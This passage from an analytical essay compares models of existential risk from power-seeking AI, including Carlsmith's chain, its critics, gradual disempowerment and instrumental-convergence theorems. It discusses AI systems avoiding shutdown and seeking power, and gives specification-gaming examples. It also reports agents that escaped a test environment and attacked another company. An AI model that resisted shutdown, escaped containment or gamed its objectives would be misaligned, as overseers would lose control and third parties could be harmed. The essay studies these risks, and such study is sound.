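If survival needs A, B and C, then the failure of any one of them is enough for catastrophe, so a survival chain is the same model as a list of alternative routes to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls models like Carlsmith's conjunctive and models with alternative routes disjunctive, and it classes a July 2022 essay by Soares as disjunctive. The entry treats both kinds as simplifications, since real disasters can mix the two. For example, a disaster might happen if C1 and C2 both hold or if C3 holds alone.

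### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith's main answer to Soares was that some arguments need more separate things to be true than others, and that a good breakdown shows how many. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them needs several, so the probabilities of those events should be multiplied. If one factor drives several steps, he would make it a separate step. On this view, a forecaster who thought Trump's campaigning skill was decisive should have estimated how likely Trump was to have that skill, then added a branch for the worlds in which he won without it.

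Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way. He thought survival requires several things to go right, and that Carlsmith had broken it down as though any one of them would be enough. In his view, this would make the estimated chance of survival too high unless the estimator was very skilled at assigning extreme conditional probabilities, and he saw no sign of that skill in Carlsmith's numbers.

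Carlsmith also thought that three steps were close to the minimum: powerful AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve that problem. He thought reasonable people could have largely separate doubts about each step, so he rejected the suggestion that he had padded the list to lower the final probability. This argument supports his three-step version better than his six-step one, which he said he felt the same way about but did not defend at length.

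He accepted that some factor might link the steps, and suggested a very fast rise in AI abilities, general incompetence in institutions, or the possibility that Yudkowsky is broadly right about AI. The last would link the steps through a forecaster's beliefs rather than through a common cause. The difficulty of alignment has no obvious causal connection with when AI arrives or how well governments react, but if Yudkowsky proved right on one of these questions, a sensible forecaster would trust his views more on the others. To represent this, a Bayesian network would need an extra variable for whose general picture of AI is correct, with arrows to many of the steps.

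As for the survival chain, Carlsmith doubted that humanity strictly needs all three conditions. It might survive with less than 20 years' warning, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. His doubt can be put into a formula. Let s be the chance of survival when at least one condition fails, and suppose that humanity always survives when all three hold. Then

P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × s

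The figure of 22.5 per cent assumes that s is zero. That can't be quite right for anyone who shares Carlsmith's view of timing. He gives a 35 per cent chance that APS systems are not feasible before 2070, and in those futures alignment doesn't need to be easy by then. If the other two conditions fail 55 per cent of the time in those futures, as the chain implies they do elsewhere, the probability of survival rises by about 19 points and s is about 25 per cent.

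To reach Carlsmith's 95 per cent, s would have to be about 94 per cent. Two people could therefore accept the same three numbers and still be as far apart as Soares and Carlsmith. They would disagree about how often humanity survives a serious failure, which a pure survival chain leaves out.

### How much of the gap fits inside the chain

Soares answered Carlsmith's own questions, which makes it possible to measure the effect of the structure for one person at least. On the three-step version he gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, a product of 77 per cent. On the six-step version he gave these answers:

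| Condition, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| 4. Deployed systems do great damage | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 5. Humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
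| Product | 5.1% | 69.0% | 13.4 |

Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent and Soares's of 77 per cent differ by about 72 points. Different numbers in the same six steps account for 64 of them, and the shorter list accounts for the other 8. The split is still about nine to one when measured in odds. Soares put his true estimate above 77 per cent, partly because he expected his later answers to rise on reflection and partly because some catastrophes fall outside Carlsmith's conditions. He mostly had in mind the accidental release of systems that nobody found attractive to deploy, and strange events that break some clause of the definitions. He did not quantify either adjustment.

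The ratios between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates are largest for conditions 3 and 5, where they disagree about what would happen. On condition 3, Soares thought alignment need not be extraordinarily hard, only too hard to finish between the first sufficiently capable system and the first careless deployment. He imagined a developer releasing a system it knew to be unsafe because a government already had a copy and was using it more recklessly. Carlsmith expected years of work on systems advanced enough for researchers to learn about the real problem, with limited trials along the way.

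On condition 5, Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everybody, so there would seldom be a warning. If one came, he expected people to waste it, as he thought they were wasting the lesson of Covid-19 about dangerous biological research. Carlsmith pointed to the public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He imagined that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that built large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an attack might be enough to prompt that response but thought the case improbably narrow. Carlsmith said he had been considering revising condition 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may be disproportionately the worlds in which humanity loses everything.

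The 8-point difference attributed to the shorter list is doubtful. Soares gave his six answers off the cuff, to the nearest 5 per cent. If each answer below 100 could be off by 2.5 points either way, the six-step total could be between 62 and 77 per cent, so rounding could explain the whole difference. He had also guessed beforehand that the longer list would give him a lower total. And he replaced Carlsmith's definition of an APS system with his own idea of which AI systems are dangerous, roughly those that can reason long and deeply enough to reach the most destructive technologies, so the two columns do not describe exactly the same events.

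A more basic limit is that the comparison shows what the chain can express, but not why anyone entered a particular number. Soares argued that listing the steps had pulled Carlsmith's answers down. If it did, part of the 64 points comes from the structure, although it appears in the table as a disagreement about numbers. Soares's own answers can't settle this because he was on guard against the fallacy. Settling it would take answers from people who had not seen the six steps, or experiments on how listing causes changes an estimate.

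### Avoiding a catastrophe and reaching safety

Eli Lifland's objection to the breakdown resembles Soares's but concerns what the questions lead people to imagine. Lifland compared AI with strategy board games, where good players look for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, such a position might be an agreement among the main developers to slow down, backed by safe AI systems that watch for dangerous ones. When readers work through Carlsmith's conditions, they tend to picture a particular system, or group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity, so they easily forget that *everybody* able to build such a system has to avoid disaster.

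In an invented example, 20 developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a disastrous system, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Carlsmith's fourth condition is about "some" deployed systems, so 64 per cent would be the correct answer to a question of that form, but a reader thinking of a typical developer might give an answer much closer to 5 per cent. The correct figure can be entered in Carlsmith's chain, but Lifland argues that people will not think of it or will find it too extreme to write down.

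Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a near-ideal future was too broad a question for his report, because it would bring in misuse of AI, mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and said he could have stressed this more. Lifland accepted that other risks were out of scope, but answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe without asking which are ideal.

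Some critics object to the outcome categories as well. The chain counts every future in which a condition fails as safe, but some of those futures can still end in disaster. Even if alignment is easy and requires only a little extra computing, firms that align their systems could lose the market to firms that don't. Someone might use obedient AI to set up a dictatorship. And, as Carlsmith allowed, people may build dangerous systems without a strong incentive.

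In the table of happy endings above, futures without strong incentives or without a hard alignment problem make up 44 per cent of Carlsmith's total probability. If a tenth of them ended in catastrophe anyway, the risk would rise by 4.4 points, from 5.1 to about 9.6 per cent. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith said the likeliest omissions were catastrophes in these same two groups, where incentives are weak or where alignment is easy but people bungle it. He didn't believe that they made up anything close to half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. He deliberately left out futures like the dictatorship, in which AI gives power to the wrong people, because his estimate covers only catastrophes that centre on misaligned systems seeking power. Whether that omission is a fault depends on whether readers take the 5 per cent as the risk from power-seeking AI or from AI as a whole.

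Optimists answer the claim that survival needs many things to go right by arguing that humanity may survive despite mistakes. Efforts that succeed often look badly run from the inside, and a safeguard with gaps still stops some accidents. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Humanity survives 12.5 per cent of the time if it needs all three, and 87.5 per cent of the time if any one is enough.

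Carlsmith describes how a series of imperfect corrections might work. AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure, people contain the damage, and each incident leads to product recalls, new laws, changed safety standards or international agreements. He notes that countries have held back from human cloning, and that accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. He also says the process could break down if AI abilities rose too quickly for anyone to learn from the failures, if safe methods cost so much that careful developers fell behind, or if a misaligned system behaved well for years until the balance of power favoured it. These possibilities bear on whether early failures would be recoverable. The more of them that are, the less survival depends on meeting every condition in a chain.

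### Catastrophe without a takeover

All the catastrophes in the six conditions involve AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental AI progress could lead to existential catastrophe without any AI doing so, as people slowly lose influence over the large systems on which society runs. Existing trends and incentives could be enough, without a single dramatic advance or an overtly hostile machine. For instance, a government that relies on income tax has a practical reason to keep its workers healthy and content. That reason weakens if machines do most of the work, even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

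A future like this could fail Carlsmith's conditions 3 and 4, because safe systems might not have been hard to build and no disobedient system would have caused a trillion dollars of damage. It could still meet the description in condition 5, since humanity would end up permanently without power. An expert who expects this outcome therefore has a structural disagreement with the chain, as expert B did in the earlier example.

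Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A *decisive* risk comes from an abrupt event such as a takeover. An *accumulative* risk builds up as AI gradually damages economic and political systems, until a society that has lost its resilience collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Lost resilience would also make a sudden takeover harder to stop, so a model has to let it change the probabilities of existing steps rather than just add a branch for it. If it raised the probability of Carlsmith's fifth condition from 40 to 60 per cent, for example, his total would go from 5.1 to 7.7 per cent with no new route added.

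The gradual accounts depend on conditions of their own. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both for assuming, sometimes without saying so, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Gradual disempowerment also requires that nobody successfully reverses the loss along the way and that it becomes permanent. Someone who multiplied middling probabilities for each of these requirements would get a small number, and a defender of the gradual route could then make the same complaint as Soares.

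### Adding routes to the total

Let A be a sudden takeover by AI and B a gradual loss of control. The probability of at least one of them is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term removes the futures that the first two count twice. Without further information about the overlap, the answer can lie anywhere between the larger of the two probabilities and their sum (or 100 per cent, if the sum exceeds it). For two invented routes with probabilities of 20 and 30 per cent:

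| How the routes overlap | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| They never happen together | 50% |
| They are independent | 44% |
| The less likely one happens only when the other does | 30% |

Routes to an AI catastrophe overlap partly because they share conditions. Suppose powerful AI has a 65 per cent chance of arriving and, if it does, each of two routes has an 80 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. Each route then has an overall probability of 52 per cent, and adding the two gives an impossible 104 per cent. The formula for independent routes gives 77 per cent, which is also impossible, because a catastrophe caused by powerful AI can't be likelier than the arrival of powerful AI. The routes can be independent only once the AI exists. If they are, the probability of catastrophe is 0.65 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or 62 per cent.

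Routes can also pre-empt one another. If an AI system seizes power in 2040, people can't gradually lose it by 2060. Experts asked for the chance of gradual disempowerment may differ on whether to allow for this, which makes their numbers incompatible. One remedy is to put the routes in order and ask for the probability of each later route, assuming the earlier ones have not happened. The answers can then be combined exactly.

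With Carlsmith's numbers, the chance of a power-seeking catastrophe once APS systems are feasible is 7.9 per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an expert gives gradual disempowerment a 10 per cent chance in the remaining futures with such systems. The total is then 0.65 × (0.079 + 0.921 × 0.10), or 11.1 per cent, a little more than double Carlsmith's original 5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues hold that the loss of influence needs no transformative advance, so their route might also be open in futures without APS systems. If the 10 per cent applied to every future without a takeover, the total would be 14.6 per cent. An estimate of 5 per cent could therefore miss more than half of the danger by leaving out one route with a modest probability.

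A list of routes ordered in this way is a survival chain. Humanity has to get past the first route, then the second given that it got past the first, and so on. This can distort estimates in the opposite direction, because a pessimist can make the probability of survival as low as they like by adding routes with moderate probabilities. Ten independent routes at 10 per cent each leave a 35 per cent chance of survival, but if all ten are the same danger described differently, the chance is 90 per cent.

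## Skeptics' objections: missing exits, doubtful links and distrust of the whole method

Pessimists complain that Carlsmith's chain leaves out routes to catastrophe. Some sceptics complain instead that it leaves out ways the danger could pass before anything happens. Others think one of its main links rests on a weak argument, or distrust any probability such a model produces. Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that scepticism about existential risk from AI has had plenty of media coverage but little rigorous treatment. Published sceptical work ranges from a working simulation to a refusal to give any numbers.

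### Whether the AI catastrophe comes first

The health-economics modeller who complained that the field neglects structure supported the complaint by changing one assumption about time. The modeller's contest essay compares Carlsmith's chain to a hurdles race with a single runner, in which AI destroys humanity if the runner clears every hurdle. Carlsmith estimates the probability that the runner finishes. The modeller thought it more useful to ask whether the runner finishes before something else ends the race. If a pandemic wipes out humanity in 2040, for example, no AI can do so in 2060. A complete solution to the alignment problem would also end the race.

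The modeller therefore built a model with three runners:

- **Out-of-control AI** follows Carlsmith's steps, on the assumption that somebody invents advanced AI before 2070.
- **Alignment research** may reach a solution so complete that the risk of losing control of AI falls to zero.
- **Another catastrophe** may happen, such as an extinction that has nothing to do with AI, a permanent totalitarian state, or the deliberate use of AI to bring about either.

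Each step in this model has a probability and also takes time. The modeller had surveyed people in the AI risk community in 2022 and took most of the inputs from their answers. The modeller then simulated the race thousands of times, drawing dates at random from those answers, but kept the probability of each step at the survey average so that any change in the result would come from the new structure.

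A chain like Carlsmith's, filled with the survey's answers, gave a 9.8 per cent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The race model gave 6.7 per cent. (One sentence in the essay mistakenly calls this fall an increase of about 30 per cent.) So in about a third of the futures in which AI would have caused a catastrophe, something else happened first. Sometimes that was another disaster, such as a nuclear war, so the risk of catastrophe from all causes fell by less.

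The difference comes from the spread of the dates. The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. About a fifth of the individual answers put alignment before catastrophe, a possibility that is lost if the model uses only the medians. As an invented example, suppose the two dates follow bell curves centred on 2055 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the dates are independent, alignment comes first 41 per cent of the time. If rapid progress in AI tends to bring both forward, so that they have a correlation of 0.8, it comes first only 30 per cent of the time. Adding time to the model therefore requires an estimate of how strongly the two dates are correlated.

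The modeller did not claim to have a better model than Carlsmith's, and listed several ways in which it was worse:

- It treats time as the thing that holds alignment research back, when the real limit might be money or expertise. Carlsmith's chain makes no such commitment.
- It treats the solution as a single event, though it may arrive in stages. Carlsmith's steps are easier to split up.
- Governments might speed up or slow down alignment funding as the danger becomes clearer. Neither model represents this, but the modeller thought the race model more likely to mislead, because it makes specific predictions about dates.
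- It is far more complicated.

The survey also had design errors, which the modeller admitted, including ambiguous questions and a failure to ask specifically about catastrophes before 2070. Respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 17.8 per cent if somebody invents advanced AI, and a little over half of that came from out-of-control AI. The ambiguity could matter a great deal, because a respondent who had already allowed for alignment arriving in time would have given a lower number, and the race model would then subtract the same possibility again. This double counting may explain part of the fall from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent.

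Carlsmith's chain can also accommodate the objection as a disagreement about numbers, if the expert wants only the total. His probabilities concern what happens by 2070, so an expert who expects alignment research to succeed in time can lower one of them. Cutting the third condition from 40 to about 27 per cent reduces the total by about a third, from 5.1 to 3.5 per cent.

The objection becomes structural when somebody asks about delay. In the race model, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because alignment research had more time to succeed. The modeller also estimated, with little confidence, that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. Carlsmith's chain has no variable for the date of invention, so it can't represent this effect whatever numbers go into it. The objection then belongs in the second grade, a missing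 branch or link, and the repair is to add dates and ask the experts again.

### Wanting power and taking all of it

Carlsmith's third and fourth conditions both draw on the idea that power is useful for almost any objective. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often go under this name:

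- **Goal Realization:** Certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the claim that artificial agents would seek power even if that meant disempowering everybody, while its defenders mostly support the claim that power would be useful to such agents. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An artificial agent might likewise find power useful and still not want to disempower everybody to get it.

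The usual answer is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, which won't have scruples about disempowering humans. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that the word covers very minor faults, such as an AI system caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that could value its other goals highly enough to outweigh it.

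Some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One agent, whose task was to minimise the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, whereas modern language models have learned from text on nearly every subject and understand what people mean by an instruction. He told GPT-4o, which he considered far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

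Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question about an outrageous plan may not predict what it does when it meets an obstacle during a long task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classed the event with ordinary accidents in complex technology. Breaking into a company falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but it is well beyond what the conversation would lead one to expect.

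### Counting the goals an agent might have

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Thorstad examines the theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, on which several later ones build. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state gives it a reward. A reward one step later counts for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

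Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best course of action starting there. E averages over the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still get, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues then shuffled the rewards among the states. They proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer options under most shuffles, and that the best policy usually keeps options open. An agent that shuts down stays in that state for ever, so under most shuffles the best policy avoids shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three states, any of which it can stay in. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states at random, the highest is in the room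 three times out of four, and a patient agent will go there to get it.

Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which an agent may do without wanting to rule humanity. He also objects that "power" here means only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save whales would seek power too.

He also shows that the same counting can easily give the opposite result. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has three, the highest reward lies in Dreamland 10 times out of 13, or 77 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, in which case they have found an easy solution to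 the problem. Or they could say that a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, but then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states.

Thorstad's last objection is that agents don't get their goals by having values shuffled among outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the road and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make that more likely. What matters is how training shapes an agent's values. He takes a more general lesson from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that nobody can show agents will seek power dangerously without substantive assumptions about what those agents are like.

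Carlsmith has partly agreed. His report already tried to avoid assuming, as the theorems do, that an AI system maximises a mathematical measure of value. His later post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, adds structure to the instrumental convergence thesis, which he thinks people too often leave vague. He suggests that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI system deciding whether to seek power faces a more complicated choice. Thorstad's bank example is similar. Most people wouldn't rob a bank, but more of them might keep money that a cash machine gave out by mistake. How much misalignment a takeover requires may therefore depend on how easy the takeover would be, which Carlsmith's six conditions don't cover separately.

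Thorstad's paper also leaves the expert to choose a number. He claims that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An expert who agrees loses a reason for giving the third and fourth conditions high probabilities, but the failure of those arguments doesn't show that the claim is false. When Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave the third condition a very low probability. He could do this without changing the steps, so by the test for structural disagreement his doubt belongs in the first grade, disagreement about numbers.

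The doubt does affect two conditions at once, which makes it easy to count twice. Thorstad restates Carlsmith's conditions as separate claims, without the requirement that each assumes the earlier ones. That does no harm in his paper, because he doesn't multiply them, but a reader who did would go wrong. Suppose an expert gives Catastrophic Goal Pursuit a 50 per cent chance, with these invented probabilities for the two conditions:

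| | Condition 3 | Condition 4, given condition 3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| If it is false | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The expert's probability that both conditions hold is the average of the last column, 24.5 per cent. An expert who averaged each condition separately would get 35 and 45 per cent, and a product of only 15.8 per cent. That product is too low because the estimate for the fourth condition still gives Catastrophic Goal Pursuit a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the third condition has come true, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is probably true as well (86 per cent, on these figures). Carlsmith told Soares that he would make a factor that drives several steps into a step of its own, and doing so would fix the problem here too.

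### A low number or a rejected variable

Ben Garfinkel, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, shared some of Thorstad's doubts. He was sceptical of instrumental convergence as the report stated it, and of comparisons with human evolution. He also thought it plausible that developers would find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. An expert with these doubts can enter a low probability for the third condition without changing the model's structure.

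Some of his other doubts are harder to assess. He asked what part planning plays in the argument, what difference it would make if AI systems consisted of separate modules, and how far the argument can rely on the notion of an "objective".

Garfinkel and Carlsmith's exchange about planning centered on the Go program AlphaGo. The full program simulates possible moves before it chooses one, and it plays better if it has more time to do so. A stripped-down version without the search plays whatever move its training has made most likely. Garfinkel thought that only the full version plans in the way a person does. Carlsmith uses the word more loosely, and says a system plans if something like a simulation helps to determine its output, even within a single pass through a neural network. He granted that Garfinkel's kind of planning brings extra dangers, since a system that can improve its decisions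 without new data may behave in new ways. But he thought the looser kind was enough for the argument, because a new system might run better simulations than its predecessors and recognize that seeking power would benefit it.

The two men may disagree about what such networks can do, but they also mean different things by a word in the definition of an APS system. Part of their dispute therefore comes from ambiguity, and asking about the two kinds of system separately would show how much they really disagree.

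The doubt about modules can be either kind. If Garfinkel expects people to use collections of narrow, specialised programs instead of planning agents, he can give the second condition a lower probability; Carlsmith left 20 per cent for this possibility. But a collection of modules might plan as a whole even if none of its parts does, and then it is unclear whether it counts as one system or several. The doubt about objectives could be more fundamental. Carlsmith traces misaligned behaviour to a system's objectives, so anyone who thinks modern systems have no objectives can't assign a probability to the third condition as he means it, and belongs in the third grade with expert E.

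One way to tell a low estimate from a rejected variable is to ask about the condition's negation. An expert who puts the third condition at 15 per cent should be willing to put an 85 per cent probability on safe systems not being much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. Thorstad would presumably accept this. An expert who finds the negation as badly posed as the original has rejected the variable, and the 15 per cent is not a probability they believe. Garfinkel gave a number for every condition, which suggests that his worry about objectives stopped short of rejection, although experts often fill in forms they doubt.

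Carlsmith lists Garfinkel among those who have suggested that the arguments for existential risk from AI have drifted. Carlsmith sees some drift but thinks the basic idea has stayed much the same: advanced agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were wrong, they might have an incentive to disempower people. Even if he is right about the basic idea, two experts who learned the argument in different years may interpret the same step differently.

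### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with a larger part of the picture. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes what they regard as the median outcome for AI. They deliberately attach no probabilities to it, but they make predictions that should show in time whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. In slides on the same work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades and judges that society is "on track" to deal with catastrophic risks, though work remains.

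They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. They set aside superintelligence, which *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply, quotes them as regarding as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six of their theses to rebut, and summarises this one as the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

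Calling superintelligence impossible is a different kind of objection from calling it meaningless. An expert who thinks it is impossible can give it a probability of zero, and the model will represent that belief correctly, but an expert who thinks the word is meaningless has no probability to give. Which objection is relevant depends on the model. Barrett and Baum's list of steps concerns an AI that surpasses humans in every respect, so Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reject one of its variables. Carlsmith's APS system has to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that confer power, so it need not be superintelligent. Someone with Narayanan and Kapoor's views could give Carlsmith's first condition a substantial probability and his fourth and fifth very low ones, on the grounds that people will notice failures and correct them.

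Narayanan and Kapoor would still disagree with what the chain implies about policy. They argue that drastic measures premised on superintelligent AI being hard to control would make matters much worse. In Carlsmith's chain, a ban on building powerful systems can only reduce the total probability, because it lowers the probability of the first condition, which is multiplied by the others. To represent Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a model would need a variable for restrictions, with an arrow to every risk they expect restrictions to raise. This is a disagreement of the second grade, like D's in the regulator example.

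Narayanan and Kapoor's newer essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), answers a writer who agrees that the economic evidence so far fits a "normal" technology but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities in fields such as hacking and biology justify "extraordinary" government measures, including limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the costs of such measures and propose investing instead in *resilience*, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The exchange suggests that people could agree on how fast AI changes the economy and still disagree about Carlsmith's later conditions.

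The AI Futures Project disputes the economic side as well, denying that advanced AI would spread slowly or that AI progress has strict "speed limits". It also denies that control would be enough without alignment. If it is right about speed, there would be less time to notice and correct failures, and a low probability for the fifth condition would be much harder to defend.

### Distrust of the numbers

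In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor attack the estimates themselves. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic:

- *Induction* uses the record of similar events, as a motor insurer does. For AI catastrophe they find no similar events. The extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent machine.
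- *Deduction* works from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. Nobody has such a theory for technological progress and its government.
- *Subjective judgement* needs one of the other two to support it. Without them, in the authors' phrase, it produces "feelings dressed up as numbers".

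titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds a warning about data that do exist. A trend fitted to the number of deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, when people are worried about future ones.

A forecaster's track record is also weak evidence of how well they estimate the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who judge events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent. G may therefore overestimate the rarest events by a factor of thousands, but the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of F outscoring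 G on the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion on the Brier rule, both common ways to score forecasts. If G's floor is ε, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier rule.

This argument is stronger against Carlsmith's total than against his individual steps. A forecaster who says 5 per cent when the truth is 0.01 per cent may never be found out, but most of the six step probabilities lie between 40 and 80 per cent, where a much shorter record would expose a bad forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can usefully forecast clearly defined AI milestones, such as results on particular tests or effects on the economy. Carlsmith's first two conditions, on what people can build and what they would gain from it, are fairly close to such milestones, but the last four are not, and splitting the risk into steps doesn't provide a record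 of past takeovers to judge them by.

They object only to using these numbers in public policy, and their grounds are empirical, so better evidence could in principle change their minds. They accept that one can give a probability to a unique event, and they do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise.

### Distrust of long arguments

Other skeptics distrust long chains of abstract reasoning in general. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) says he is uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070, though he still thinks the risk is important. He points to selection effects in which arguments people discover and pass on, bad habits of reasoning among those who discuss AI risk, and the uncertainty that builds up when an argument has several steps that each use an imperfect concept.

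Suppose an argument has six steps, each with a 90 per cent probability, which gives 53 per cent overall. Suppose also that each step has a 5 per cent chance of using concepts that don't fit the real world. The whole argument then applies 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶) and contributes 39 percentage points to the estimate. In the other 26 per cent of cases the argument fails, but catastrophe could still happen, so the total could be anything from 39 to 66 per cent. Distrust of the argument lowers the estimate only when it comes with a belief that catastrophe is unlikely for other reasons. To include this objection, the model would need a branch for "the argument doesn't apply", which puts the objection in the second grade.

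The same distrust may lie behind some of the low estimates from *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, superforecasters were far less worried about AI than the AI experts were. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, with a financial incentive, but few people changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. But we can't tell from the estimates alone which ones came from distrust, because a forecaster who discounts every long argument could give the same low figure as one who has studied this argument and found a weak step.

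### What a refusal still assumes

People who refuse to build a model usually have one in their heads. The health-economics modeller noticed that writers on AI risk often hint that their real model is too complicated to write down. The modeller replied that a model is a tool that doesn't commit anyone to a worldview, so even a crude one is useful because it gives other people something specific to criticise.

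A government faces a similar problem when deciding on a policy. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost one unit and cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. The restriction is worth its cost if the risk exceeds 0.4 per cent, because 0.25 × 0.004 × 1,000 = 1. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk were below 0.4 per cent, even if the official has refused to estimate it.

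Narayanan and Kapoor have an answer, because cost isn't their only objection to restrictions. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, whoever wants a restriction therefore bears the burden of proof, and governments should choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. Someone can hold this position without assigning any probability to catastrophe. The three grades sort experts by whether a model can express their probabilities, so they can't classify someone who declines to assign any.

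But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions on AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and this claim does depend on a model. It implies that they can tell which way a policy would move the risk, though they think nobody can estimate the risk itself. This is possible, just as a doctor may know that smoking makes a disease more likely without knowing how common the disease is. The doctor's confidence comes from evidence about causes, however, and a sceptic could fairly ask Narayanan and Kapoor which steps towards catastrophe the restrictions would make more likely, and how they know.

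## How structure decides what uncertainty does to the estimate

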